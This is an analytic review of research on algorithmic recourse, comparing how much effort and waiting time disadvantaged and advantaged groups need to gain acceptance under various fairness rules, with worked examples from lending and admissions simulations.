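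Each simulation started with 1,000 people and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the 100 people with the highest scores got places and left, and 100 newcomers arrived, half from each group. A person's score was the average of two features. Rejected people received advice on reaching the current bar and could overshoot it or fall short. High performers had the same distribution of features in both groups, but the lower performers' means differed between groups. Bell and colleagues varied this gap from zero to three standard deviations. They also had the groups improve equally fast on average, or one twice as fast as the other. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

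| Starting gap (standard deviations) | Effort ratio, equal pace | Extra wait, equal pace | Effort ratio, advantaged faster | Extra wait, advantaged faster | Effort ratio, disadvantaged faster | Extra wait, disadvantaged faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.06 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 1.84 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 2.26 | 1.43 | −0.45 |
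| 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 2.53 | 1.61 | −0.17 |

(A positive extra wait means that the disadvantaged group waited longer.)

When both groups improve at the same pace, both gaps grow steadily with the starting gap. When the advantaged group also improves faster, the extra wait reaches 2.53 rounds. How serious this is depends on the length of a round, which the simulation doesn't specify. If people can reapply every six months, 1.57 rounds is about nine months. If a university admits students once a year, it is more than a year and a half.

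The last two columns show what happens when the disadvantaged group improves twice as fast. Bell and colleagues write that the increased effort brings no significant gain in waiting time, and conclude that effort alone may not overcome a worse start. Their own figures support a different reading. At the largest starting gap, the disadvantaged group goes from waiting 1.57 rounds longer at equal pace to waiting slightly less than the other group. Faster improvement therefore can close the waiting gap, but the successful members of the group still make 1.61 times as much effort. (The discussion in the paper assigns the ratios of 1.43 and 1.61 to starting gaps of one and two standard deviations, but they belong to gaps of two and three.)

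The invented applicants show that two people can wait equally long even though one has to improve more. Suppose the bar rises by 1 point per round. The applicant who starts 6 points below it can match the other's wait of 3 rounds by gaining 3 points per round instead of 2. She then gains 9 points in total, while the other applicant gains 6.

The simulation measures effort as improvement in a person's score, so it doesn't capture how hard each point is to gain. This matters most when the advantaged group improves faster. The effort ratio is then 1.43, which looks better than the 1.64 at equal pace, although the disadvantaged group waits almost a round longer. The simulation doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for the slower pace. If the disadvantaged group improves at half the pace because each point takes its members twice as much work, they do about 2.9 times as much work per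 success as the advantaged group. If they improve more slowly because they work less, the ratio of 1.43 is correct.

Bell and colleagues also offer a proof that the effort ratio is proportional to the ratio of the groups' average effort per round, but the results contradict this. With no starting gap, doubling the disadvantaged group's relative pace raises the effort ratio only from 1.00 to 1.06. The proof adds up effort over the same number of rounds for both groups, but people who improve faster get their places sooner and stop. A person's total effort depends much more on how far she has to improve than on her pace.

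Part of the waiting gap probably comes from an assumption about motivation. The simulation makes people more likely to act when they are close to the bar, so someone who starts lower has further to go and also tends to act less often. This is plausible for some applicants, but the size of the effect is an assumption, and the gap could be smaller in a population that responded to a large shortfall by trying harder.

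The groups' waiting times differed this much even though Bell and colleagues report nearly equal acceptance rates in the two groups (close to demographic parity) at every starting gap. The rates can't have been exactly equal in every round, because reserving a proportional share of places for each group almost eliminated the waiting gap. If each group had already been getting that share, reserving it would have selected the same people, apart from ties.

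### Three attempts to close the gaps

Bell and colleagues compared this remedy, which they call circumstance-normalized selection, with data augmentation. Circumstance-normalized selection gives each group places in proportion to its size and fills them with the group's highest scorers. Data augmentation, which Ferrario and Loi designed to keep advice valid when a model changes, adds improved versions of rejected people to the training data and retrains the model. The next table gives the results for a starting gap of three standard deviations.

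| Remedy | Effort ratio, equal pace | Extra wait, equal pace | Effort ratio, advantaged faster | Extra wait, advantaged faster | Effort ratio, disadvantaged faster | Extra wait, disadvantaged faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 2.53 | 1.61 | −0.17 |
| Shared places | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.98 | −0.03 | 1.67 | −0.05 |
| Data augmentation | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.17 | 3.30 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
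| Both | 1.06 | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.18 | 0.03 |

Sharing places brings the extra wait close to zero at every pace. It also narrows the effort gap when the groups improve equally fast, but widens it when the disadvantaged group improves faster. In that case the effort ratio rises at every starting gap, including from 1.06 to 1.37 when the groups start level, although Bell and colleagues describe the result as a smaller improvement. The ratio probably rises because people now compete only within their own group. Equal shares of places lead to roughly equal waits, so the group that gains more points per round has gained more by the time its members get in. This could also explain why the ratio falls as low as 0.74 when the groups start level and the advantaged group improves faster.

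Data augmentation brings the effort ratio closer to 1 at this starting gap, but it lengthens the disadvantaged group's wait relative to the other group's. The relative wait lengthens in all nine combinations of pace and starting gap in which the disadvantaged group starts lower. Bell and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that retraining the model moves the bar closer to the rejected people, so each needs less effort to cross it, but more of them cross and compete for the same 100 places.

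These results only compare groups, so they don't show whether anyone's wait became shorter. The number of places is fixed, so sharing them must delay some people in the advantaged group who would otherwise have got in. It can also mean choosing people with lower scores. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but leave its size to future work. They recommend using both remedies together, or shared places alone if only waiting time matters.

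They also tested Gupta and colleagues' method of equalizing the groups' average distance to the boundary. In one run, the boundary gradually reversed direction. At the start, people had to raise one of their features to be accepted, but by round 15 they had to lower both. The averages come from only ten runs and vary widely. With equal pace and a starting gap of three standard deviations, the effort ratio was 0.94, with a reported margin of ±1.43. In two other settings the average ratio was negative, which makes no sense for effort but can happen if a measure counts changes in scores and the scores fall. These results aren't strong evidence of how the method typically behaves, but they do show that a fairness rule designed for a single decision can have perverse effects when an institution applies it repeatedly to people who respond to it.

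Another suggestion is to judge returning applicants only by how much they have improved, for example when people appeal a social media ban. Bell and colleagues didn't simulate this. For loans or school places, this rule would give people a reason to weaken their first application.

### The people who never get in

Both measures are averages over only the people who eventually succeed. In the simulation, 1,000 people were present at the start, 1,900 more arrived, and 2,000 got places, so both averages leave out the 900 still waiting at the end. If the disadvantaged group has more people still waiting, or if they have waited longer, the reported gaps are too small.

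Bell and colleagues respond that they also ran experiments that included this "wasted effort" and that their findings did not change. They give no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the gaps stayed the same size or only kept the same direction. Their reply also applies only to the people in their simulation, who never give up.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its simulation, people become more likely to leave after each failed attempt and when the advice demands larger changes. People may also delay reapplying, so the system is designed to give advice that stays valid for a set number of rounds. Dropouts could make time-to-recourse misleading. Suppose three disadvantaged applicants would succeed after 2, 4 and 9 rounds, an average of 5. If the third gives up and is left out of the average, it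 falls to 3, even though the other two succeed no sooner.

Ceccon and colleagues also reward their system for giving rejected people similar target scores, but those who start with lower scores must still improve more to reach them.

In one of Jabbari's experiments, on the *Adult* dataset, the system chose whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. It advised 84% of the rejected men who could have reached the old acceptance threshold within their effort budget, but only 67% of the rejected women who could have done so. Advice raised the chance of acceptance by about 23 percentage points among all rejected men and 11 among all rejected women. Average effort, including effort that didn't lead to acceptance, was 0.276 for men and 0.161 for women. Dividing effort by the gain in acceptances gives a rough estimate of 1.2 units per extra success for men and 1.4 for women, so women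 made less effort on average but more for each success. The experiment covers only one round of reapplication, so it can't show how much longer those who failed would wait.

### When delay decides whether people try

In the simulations by Bell and colleagues, people don't weigh the wait against the reward. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, make this choice the centre of their model. A person's score $x$ is the similarity between her skills and an ideal profile, from 0 to 1, and the institution accepts her once it reaches a bar $\theta$. She chooses an effort $k$ between 0 and 1 at the start, and her skills then improve gradually. From a starting score $x_0$, she reaches the bar after

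$$H = \frac{\ln A}{\ln(1 + k)}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{x_0^{-2} - 1}{\theta^{-2} - 1}}$$

rounds. The reward loses value with each round of waiting, at a discount rate $\rho$, so her benefit minus effort is

$$U = \frac{1}{(1 + \rho)^H} - k.$$

More effort shortens the wait but is a greater burden. Effort is worthwhile only if $\ln A \cdot \ln(1 + \rho)$ is below about 0.316. Otherwise, her best choice is to give up. For a bar of 0.8, the formulas give these best choices.

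| Starting score | Discount rate per round | Effort | Wait in rounds | Benefit minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.26 | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 | Never accepted | 0 |

At the lower discount rate, the person who starts further back makes more effort and still waits longer, but at the higher rate she gives up, while the other person tries harder to get in sooner. An applicant might have a high discount rate because she needs the money soon or has only one year to prepare for university. The same delay can therefore exclude people with less time to spare, even if they start from the same score as others.

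Xie and colleagues also consider people who forget what they have learned. In that case, effort moves a person only part of the way to the ideal profile, and where she ends up depends on both her effort and her starting skills. Someone who starts far below the bar may stop improving before she reaches it, however long she waits.

The paper analyses each group separately, looking for the bar that would produce the most total improvement in that group, and doesn't compare groups' waits or efforts. It uses synthetic exam scores for men and women, and credit scores from the Federal Reserve Board's report for four racial groups. In the fitted credit score distributions, the average starting score is 0.53 for white people and 0.19 for Black people. These averages suggest that, with a common bar of 0.8 and equal effort, someone starting at 0.19 would wait about 2.6 times as long as someone starting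 at 0.53. The exact ratio means little, because nothing in the data shows that a credit score measures similarity to an ideal borrower in the way the formula requires.

Skills fade in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* as well, but people can climb through several levels, each with a higher bar and a larger reward. They keep only a fraction $\gamma$ of their skill from one round to the next, receive a boost of $\delta$ for each level above the lowest, and can fall back a level. When there are two levels and the boost alone can't keep people's skill at the bar, those who start too far below it do nothing. Over time, everyone either settles at the bar or loses all their skill at the lowest level, so two people with almost the same starting skill can end up with permanently different outcomes.

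Smaller steps can prevent this. If people keep 90% of their skill each round and each level adds 0.2, someone on the second level with a skill of 2 loses 0.2 and gains 0.2, so she can stay there without further effort. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the reward and the cost of gaming, bars spaced 2 points apart would with these numbers lead people to climb honestly as high as the institution wants.

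The paper doesn't compare groups either, although it warns that such systems could disadvantage groups with high effort costs. Its design goal requires people from every starting point to reach the top eventually, but sets no limit on how long they take. A group that starts lower could therefore spend many more rounds on the lower levels, where the rewards are smaller.

Unequal costs can also prevent people from reaching the top honestly. The smallest reward per level that makes the design possible is proportional to the cost of improvement, so if a group's cost per unit of skill is 20% higher, its minimum reward must be 20% higher too. In simulations based on credit scores, underestimating this cost by 10% led to no gaming in the long run, but underestimating it by 30% led to gaming 99% of the time, because the institution set bars that people couldn't reach by honest effort. An institution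 that designed its levels around the advantaged group's costs could underestimate the disadvantaged group's costs in the same way.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a companion paper, makes promotion partly random and removes the boost from higher levels. It also has no group comparison, but notes that skills may fade at different rates in different groups. When people consider only the next round's reward, no sequence of bars can induce them to honestly build skill beyond a certain limit. By the paper's formula, this limit is less than half as high for people who lose 10% of their skill each round as for otherwise identical people who lose 5%.

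## Do fair decisions make the effort fair?

Lenders, regulators and researchers mostly judge fairness by who gets a positive decision. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, and equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among their qualified members. Neither criterion measures how far rejected people are from the acceptance threshold, so a rule can satisfy both and still require much more effort from one group. In the simulation by Bell and colleagues, for example, acceptance rates were nearly equal, but the disadvantaged group waited longer. An institution that raises its threshold to equalize rates can even widen the effort gap.

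### Equal rates, unequal distances

Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 in the advantaged group and from 0 to 100 in the disadvantaged group. A lender wants to accept 40% of each group, so it sets a cutoff of 80 for the first and 60 for the second, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The rejected advantaged applicants score between 50 and 80 and are 15 points short on average. The rejected disadvantaged applicants score between 0 and 60 and are 30 points short on average, twice as far, even though their cutoff is 20 points lower.

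An acceptance rate depends only on how many people are below the bar, while effort also depends on where below it they are. Let $H_g(l)$ be the share of group $g$ scoring $l$ or less. Demographic parity fixes the height of this curve at the bar. But if each point takes one unit of effort, a group's average required effort is the whole area under the curve up to the bar. When both groups face the same bar $t$, the effort gap is therefore the area between their curves, as it was for the credit scores:

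$$\int_0^t \left[H_d(l) - H_a(l)\right] dl.$$

The bracket is the difference in acceptance rates with the bar at $l$. The effort gap at a bar of 60 is therefore the sum of the acceptance gaps at every bar from 0 to 60, and equalizing rates at 60 removes only the last one. A much stronger condition would limit the effort gap. If acceptance rates differed by at most 5 percentage points at every bar up to 60, average required effort could differ by at most 3 points. The same algebra links equal opportunity to the social gap, with $H_g$ counting only qualified people.

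Keswani and Celis also show that standard fairness constraints don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups in the cost of changing features. They use the connection between this gap and acceptance rates to design a training method that directly lowers the disadvantaged group's cost, and report that it works on several real datasets.

### Rejected women in mortgage data

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, looked for such a gap in American mortgages. They linked federal records of borrowers' gender and income to loan terms and repayments from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. Their final sample has 9,195 loans from 2018, 3,794 to women and 5,401 to men. About 93% of each group never fell 90 days behind on payments, and average credit scores were almost identical. Women had lower average incomes but also smaller loans.

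Fang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of repayment. They treated anyone with a probability below 50% as rejected. Let $q(x)$ be the amount by which a rejected person's total falls short, $w$ the model's weights, and $W$ a matrix that records how difficult each feature is to change. The least effort that reaches the bar is then

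$$c(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\lVert W^{-1/2} w \rVert}.$$

The denominator is the number of points a person gains per unit of effort from the most efficient combination of changes. Features that applicants can't change, such as the purpose of the loan, get a difficulty of 100 million, which in practice rules out changing them.

This formula treats every feature as independent. A second version allows for knock-on effects between features and, like the causal measure of von Kügelgen and colleagues, counts only the changes that a person makes herself. If $A$ holds the direct effects of features on each other, the matrix $P = (I - A)^{-1}$ adds up the direct and indirect ones, and the least effort becomes

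$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\lVert W^{-1/2} P^{\top} w \rVert}.$$

The knock-on effects can help an applicant or hold her back, so causal effort may be lower or higher than effort measured without causal links. But for any one model, both denominators are the same for every applicant, so adding causal links rescales everyone's effort by the same factor. It can't change which group needs more effort, or how many times more.

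The ordinary model met demographic parity almost exactly without any fairness constraint, so adding one made no difference. Rejected women still tended to be further from the approval threshold than rejected men. The same pattern appeared in models trained for equal error rates and in models trained for equal precision, under which approved women and approved men repay at equal rates.

Fang and colleagues call this clear evidence of "masked inequality", but the gap looks fairly uncertain. Under demographic parity, the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative effort curves averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093. The test set had 1,839 people, and the model rejected several hundred of them. With samples of that size, two groups with identical distributions would typically show a difference of 0.07 to 0.09 by chance. The paper doesn't report average effort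 for women and men, so it doesn't establish how much more effort women needed.

The rejections were hypothetical too, because the data contain only loans that lenders had approved. The model was about 72% accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been 93% accurate, because only 7% of borrowers defaulted. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have been borrowers who repaid but whom the model would have rejected. This means the study measures the effort people would need to satisfy a much stricter lender than the one that gave them a mortgage.

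One of the paper's examples shows that units of effort may be a poor measure of hardship. A rejected applicant with an income of $92,000 receives five alternative plans, all of which include finding a co-borrower. One plan also requires $6,980 more income, and another requires $99,320 more, which would more than double the applicant's income. These two plans count as 0.1587 and 0.1602 units of effort, though few applicants would find them equally hard.

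### What it costs to train for equal effort

To reduce the gap, Fang and colleagues added a penalty to the model's training, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the difference in average effort between rejected women and rejected men. The table shows the results for several values of $\lambda$. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. The return is interest revenue minus expected loss, divided by a measure of how large losses could be in a very bad year.

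| Penalty | Cut in effort gap | AUC | Accuracy | Expected loss per approved loan | Revenue per approved loan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.724 | 71.9% | $7,251 | $9,972 | 0.115 |
| Independent features, $\lambda = 0.04$ | 10% | 0.724 | 71.4% | $7,186 | $9,866 | 0.115 |
| Independent features, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 45% | 0.722 | 70.2% | $7,068 | $9,471 | 0.108 |
| Independent features, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 60% | 0.722 | 70.6% | $7,131 | $9,401 | 0.103 |
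| Causal links, $\lambda = 0.04$ | 91% | 0.669 | 70.1% | $8,770 | $9,698 | 0.037 |
| Causal links, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 99% | 0.665 | 66.5% | $8,885 | $9,820 | 0.036 |
| Causal links, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 96% | 0.650 | 63.0% | $8,899 | $9,964 | 0.040 |

The first kind of penalty cuts the gap by more than half, but only at the largest weight. It modestly reduces revenue minus expected loss, from about $2,720 per approved loan to $2,270. With the causal penalty, that return falls to about $930 even at the smallest weight. Fang and colleagues stress that the return "remains positive", but the lender loses about two thirds of it.

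The 91% cut may also be weaker evidence of equality than it seems. The gap is an absolute difference, so a model can reduce it either by bringing the groups closer together or by shrinking everyone's measured effort. The causal formula makes the second easy, because a model that puts more weight on features with large knock-on effects lowers effort for all applicants. The largest difference between the cumulative curves helps distinguish the two, because it doesn't change when everyone's effort shrinks by the same factor. This difference fell only from 0.126 to 0.108 while the causal gap fell by 91%. Under the other penalty with the same weight, it fell to 0.075, although the gap fell by just 10%.

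These differences are noisy, and two groups can have equal averages but differently shaped distributions. Still, the figures suggest that much of the reduction in the causal measure came from lowering effort overall. That would help rejected applicants if the estimated causal links are right, but rejected women might still need about the same multiple of men's effort as before.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the penalty on independent features may lead the model to reject some borrowers it would otherwise have narrowly approved. These rejections can lower a penalty based on the average shortfall among rejected people. If six rejected women are 19 points short on average and the lender also rejects a seventh who is 1 point short, the average falls to 16.4. The measured gap shrinks, but nobody needs less effort and one more woman has no loan.

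The size of the causal effect depends on the type of model. With support vector machines, both penalties cut the gap by about 60% to 70% at the higher weights, and predictions and returns stayed broadly stable. Fang and colleagues also tried a penalty that compares each rejected person with a hypothetical version of that person with the other gender. This cut the individual gap by more than 99% at the largest weight, with almost no loss of accuracy or return. But this penalty covers only the differences that the estimated causal model attributes to gender, so much of the gap between rejected women and rejected men could remain.

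Training for equal effort also made some decisions fairer. The difference in error rates between women and men fell from 0.013 to 0.010 under the strongest penalty on independent features, and to about 0.002 under the causal penalties.

### When people react to a fair rule

The comparison so far has been between people's starting positions, but even equal acceptance rates may not last once people react. In the example with separate bars of 80 and 60, suppose everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 30 points. All the advantaged applicants get in, but the disadvantaged applicants who start below 30 don't, so acceptance rates rise from 40% in each group to 100% for the advantaged and 70% for the disadvantaged.

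Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, found that reactions can make a rule trained for fairness less fair than an ordinary one. They call this fairness reversal. Their ordinary rule maximizes accuracy, while their fair rule maximizes

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{gap between groups},$$

where the gap may be in acceptance rates or in acceptance rates among qualified or unqualified people. The designers of both rules assume that nobody will react, and people then game whichever rule they face.

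With the even distributions from before and a single bar of 60, the lender accepts 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. It can halve this 40-point gap by raising the bar to 80, where it accepts 40% and 20%, or by lowering it to 20, where it accepts 100% and 80%. If people can climb 10 points, each bar accepts the same people as a bar 10 points lower would if nobody reacted. The table shows the gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points, for different climbs.

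| Points people can climb | Gap with a bar of 60 | Gap with a bar of 80 | Gap with a bar of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The gap is widest when a bar works like one at 50, because it then admits everyone in the advantaged group but only half of the disadvantaged group. The bar of 80 looked fair because it excluded many advantaged applicants, but most of them were close to it, so they are the first to climb over. If applicants can climb more than 20 points, the bar of 80 produces a wider gap than the original bar of 60. The bar of 20 never has this problem, because everyone it excludes is disadvantaged and any climbing brings more of them in.

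The two ways of halving the gap also have opposite effects on the difference in effort. Averaged over each whole group, the disadvantaged group must climb 17 points more than the advantaged group to reach a bar of 60. Raising the bar to 80 increases this difference to 23 points, while lowering the bar to 20 reduces the difference to 2. Someone who compared only the acceptance rates before anyone reacted would judge the two bars equally fair.

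Estornell and colleagues prove that when there is one feature and the fairer rule has the higher bar, there is always some limit on effort that produces a reversal, which by their definition includes a tie. If error and unfairness each have a single turning point as the bar moves, reversal happens only when the fairer rule has the higher bar. For rules with many features, they prove that a fair rule leads to reversal if it accepts only some of the people the ordinary rule accepts and nobody else.

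Whether training produces such a rule depends on who is just above the ordinary bar. In the example, the share of the advantaged group there is twice that of the disadvantaged group, so excluding people near the bar narrows the gap. Lowering the bar slightly from 60 would widen the gap, and the lender would have to go below 40 to narrow it. A lender that cares only a little about fairness will therefore raise the bar, since that loses less accuracy. Estornell and colleagues find that, for demographic parity in general, the fair rule is the stricter one only when the weight on fairness is small enough. Institutions that want somewhat more fairness without losing much accuracy are thus most at risk of reversal.

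Their experiments used five standard datasets, with four types of ordinary classifier and three methods for making them fairer. Reversals were common but not universal, and often occurred over a considerable range of effort limits. The next table gives acceptance rates before anyone reacts, for three examples with two features each.

| Dataset and desired outcome | Advantaged group, ordinary rule | Advantaged group, fair rule | Disadvantaged group, ordinary rule | Disadvantaged group, fair rule |
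|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult*, high income (men and women) | 63% | 42% | 45% | 39% |
| Communities, low crime (white and non-white) | 84% | 62% | 26% | 23% |
| Law students, passing the bar exam (white and non-white) | 64% | 62% | 35% | 51% |

On *Adult*, the fair rule cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 3 by rejecting a third of the men the ordinary rule accepted. It also accepted fewer women, so women gained only relative to men. Once people could game the rule, it became less fair than the ordinary one. Among the law students, most of the change came from accepting more non-white students, and the fair rule stayed fairer over a broad range of effort limits.

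The dataset alone doesn't determine which of these happens. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, found that reversal was common on the law school data when the rules used all the ordinal features. It was rare on data about reoffending, partly because the most predictive features there had a weaker link to race. The papers plot the size of the reversals but don't summarize it in numbers, so they give better evidence that reversals are common than of how large they typically are. The reactions are also simulated, mostly using straight-line distance as the cost of changing features. In the crime data, the units that supposedly game the rule are whole communities, which is hard to take literally.

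The higher bar also becomes more accurate than the ordinary one for some effort limits, because the only mistakes gaming can cause are wrong acceptances, and unqualified people have a harder time reaching a high bar. In the example, if people who start at 60 or above are the qualified ones and everyone can climb 20 points, a lender that cared only about accuracy would also set the bar at 80. Reversal therefore compares a fair rule with an ordinary rule whose designer didn't expect gaming. Estornell and colleagues leave open how often a fair rule would do worse than an ordinary one if both designers expected gaming.

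### When the institution expects the reaction

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares a firm that anticipates people's reactions with one that doesn't. The firm sets a score threshold for each group and may have to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Each person can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score by more and makes the person qualified. Both raise the score by a random amount, so nobody can be sure of doing just enough to reach the threshold.

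A simplified example with fixed score increases shows how a fairness constraint can weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose gaming takes 0.2 units of effort and adds 10 points, improvement takes 0.5 units and adds 25 points, and a positive decision is worth 1 unit of effort. The table shows what disadvantaged applicants do if their bar is 60 and if the firm lowers it to 50 to equalize acceptance rates.

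| Starting score | Bar of 60 | Bar of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | Game | Already accepted |
| 40–49 | Improve | Game |
| 35–39 | Improve | Improve |
| 25–34 | Do nothing | Improve |
| Below 25 | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The lower bar doesn't require more effort from anyone, and it requires less from many people. But people who start in the forties switch from improving to gaming, while those who start between 25 and 34 begin to improve. If more of the group starts in the forties, fewer people improve overall. (Economists ask a similar question about affirmative action in contests, where help for one side can either encourage or discourage its effort.)

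Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that ignores how people will react can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve in this way, even if the two groups face the same costs now and differ only in their past qualifications or scores. A firm that anticipates reactions sets stricter bars, which make gaming less likely to succeed and push unqualified people towards improvement. It can satisfy the same fairness criterion while preserving or even strengthening the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Their numerical experiments show the same contrast. The experiments use partly synthetic populations built from real credit-score statistics, but the costs and effects of gaming and improvement are assumptions, so the results can't show how large the effect would be among real borrowers.

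The paper describes this as improving fairness "for free", which is true only for the firm, because applicants make the extra effort. In the example, an applicant who starts at 45 needs an effort of 0.5 to pass the bar of 60 and only 0.2 to pass the bar of 50. The stricter bar leaves her better qualified, which may well be worth the extra 0.3 to her. A firm that equalizes acceptance rates by getting the disadvantaged group to improve more can therefore widen the gap in exerted effort between the groups.

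Another option is to control what people know about the fairness constraint. According to *Partial Fairness Awareness*, if an institution publishes its constraint, the advantaged group can exploit it and cause a reversal, but if the institution keeps it private, it ends up rejecting qualified people. The paper proposes a compromise in which the institution reveals a set of candidate constraints but not which one applies.

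Suppose applicants to the lender from earlier, who pay 0.05 per point for a loan worth 1, know only that the bar is 60 or 80, with equal probability. An unqualified applicant at 45 would have to spend 0.75 to reach 60, for an even chance of a loan, so she doesn't try, and the uncertainty has prevented gaming. But a qualified applicant at 65 would also have to spend 0.75 to reach 80, and the extra points would make a difference only half the time, so she stays where she is too. If the bar turns out to be 80, the lender rejects her, although she would have climbed to it if she had known. Revealing a set of possible bars can therefore reduce the harm from secrecy without removing it.

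The first half of the dilemma also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The paper restates the result of Estornell and colleagues as a general lemma, omitting the condition that the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one. An institution that becomes fairer by accepting more disadvantaged people has much less reason to hide its constraint. In the model of Estornell and colleagues, people respond to the rule, whatever the reason for it. If applicants can see that the bar is 80, it makes no difference whether they know that the lender set it there for fairness.

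## Do disadvantaged people in fact work harder, or give up?

A group that needs more effort to reach the bar can end up putting in less effort, because more of its members give up. Whether the group works harder overall depends on how many give up and how much more the others have to do.

### Priced out

In the two invented groups of qualified people, likelihoods are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0.2 to 1 in the disadvantaged group. Suppose the bar is 0.7, each unit of distance takes 4 units of effort, and acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort. Nobody will move up by more than 0.25, so everyone who starts below 0.45 gives up.

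| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Average required effort | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Average exerted effort | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Already above the bar | 50% | 38% |
| Climb to the bar | 42% | 31% |
| Give up | 8% | 31% |
| Average effort of those who climb | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The disadvantaged group needs about twice as much effort as the other group to reach the bar, but exerts a quarter less. Those who do work their way up to the bar exert 0.5 on average in both groups, because in both they start between 0.45 and 0.7. A measure that counts only successes, such as effort-to-recourse, would therefore show no gap, even though almost a third of the disadvantaged group's qualified people give up because reaching the bar takes more effort than it is worth to them.

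The comparison reverses if acceptance is valuable enough. The next table keeps the bar at 0.7 and changes only the value of acceptance.

| Value of acceptance | Exerted effort, advantaged | Exerted effort, disadvantaged | Give up, advantaged | Give up, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 29% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 8% | 31% |
| 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0% | 0% |

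At a value of 2, nobody gives up, and both groups exert exactly the effort required of them. The disadvantaged group begins to work harder than the other at a value of about 1.4, when a fifth of its qualified members still give up. So low effort in a group is poor evidence that its members care little about the result.

### When places are limited

A larger reward leads people who had given up to try again only if the threshold stays the same. If the number of places is fixed, the larger reward also makes everyone else try harder, which raises the threshold. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) study this kind of contest in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*.

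In the paper's model, each candidate aims for a level of achievement $m$, and her actual quality is $m$ plus or minus some luck. Reaching $m$ costs her $Cm^2/2$, where $C$ is higher in the disadvantaged group. The institution sees a noisy estimate of each candidate's quality and selects a fixed share of all candidates. Each selected candidate receives a reward $S$. The paper calls $m$ "effort", but the cost $Cm^2/2$ is the quantity comparable with required effort.

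When the reward is large, luck matters little, and a candidate aims just above the bar for as long as this costs her less than $S$. She drops out when the bar passes

$$\theta^{\text{drop}} \approx \sqrt{2S/C}.$$

Suppose the reward is 200, $C$ is 1 in the advantaged group and 4 in the disadvantaged group, and 40% of candidates are advantaged. Advantaged candidates drop out when the bar reaches 20, and disadvantaged candidates drop out when it reaches 10.

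If there are places for 10% of candidates, the advantaged group can fill them all. Its members compete until the bar reaches 20, where the effort needed to get in equals the reward of 200. A disadvantaged candidate would need 800 units of effort to reach that bar, so none of them tries. If there are places for 60%, the advantaged group can't fill them all, and the bar settles at 10. Every advantaged candidate then gets in with 50 units of effort, while a third of the disadvantaged candidates get in with 200 units each.

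The table compares this open competition with demographic parity, under which each group competes only for its own share of places. The figures are the values the model approaches as rewards grow large.

| Places | Rule | Advantaged who try | Disadvantaged who try | Average cost, advantaged | Average cost, disadvantaged | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Open competition | 25% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 20 |
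| 10% | Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 60% | Open competition | 100% | 33% | 50 | 67 | 10 |
| 60% | Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | 120 | 120 | 14 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that, for large rewards, the group with lower costs always makes the greater average effort in open competition. This holds when effort is measured by achievement, which in the third row averages 10 in the advantaged group and 3.3 in the disadvantaged group. It doesn't always hold when effort is measured by the cost people bear, since the disadvantaged group's average cost is higher in that row.

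The same distinction matters under demographic parity. The disadvantaged group's average achievement approaches a fixed fraction of the other group's. That fraction, which is one half in this example, is the square root of the ratio of the groups' costs. But the average cost is the same in both groups, because the members of each group compete until the cost of their effort nearly equals the reward.

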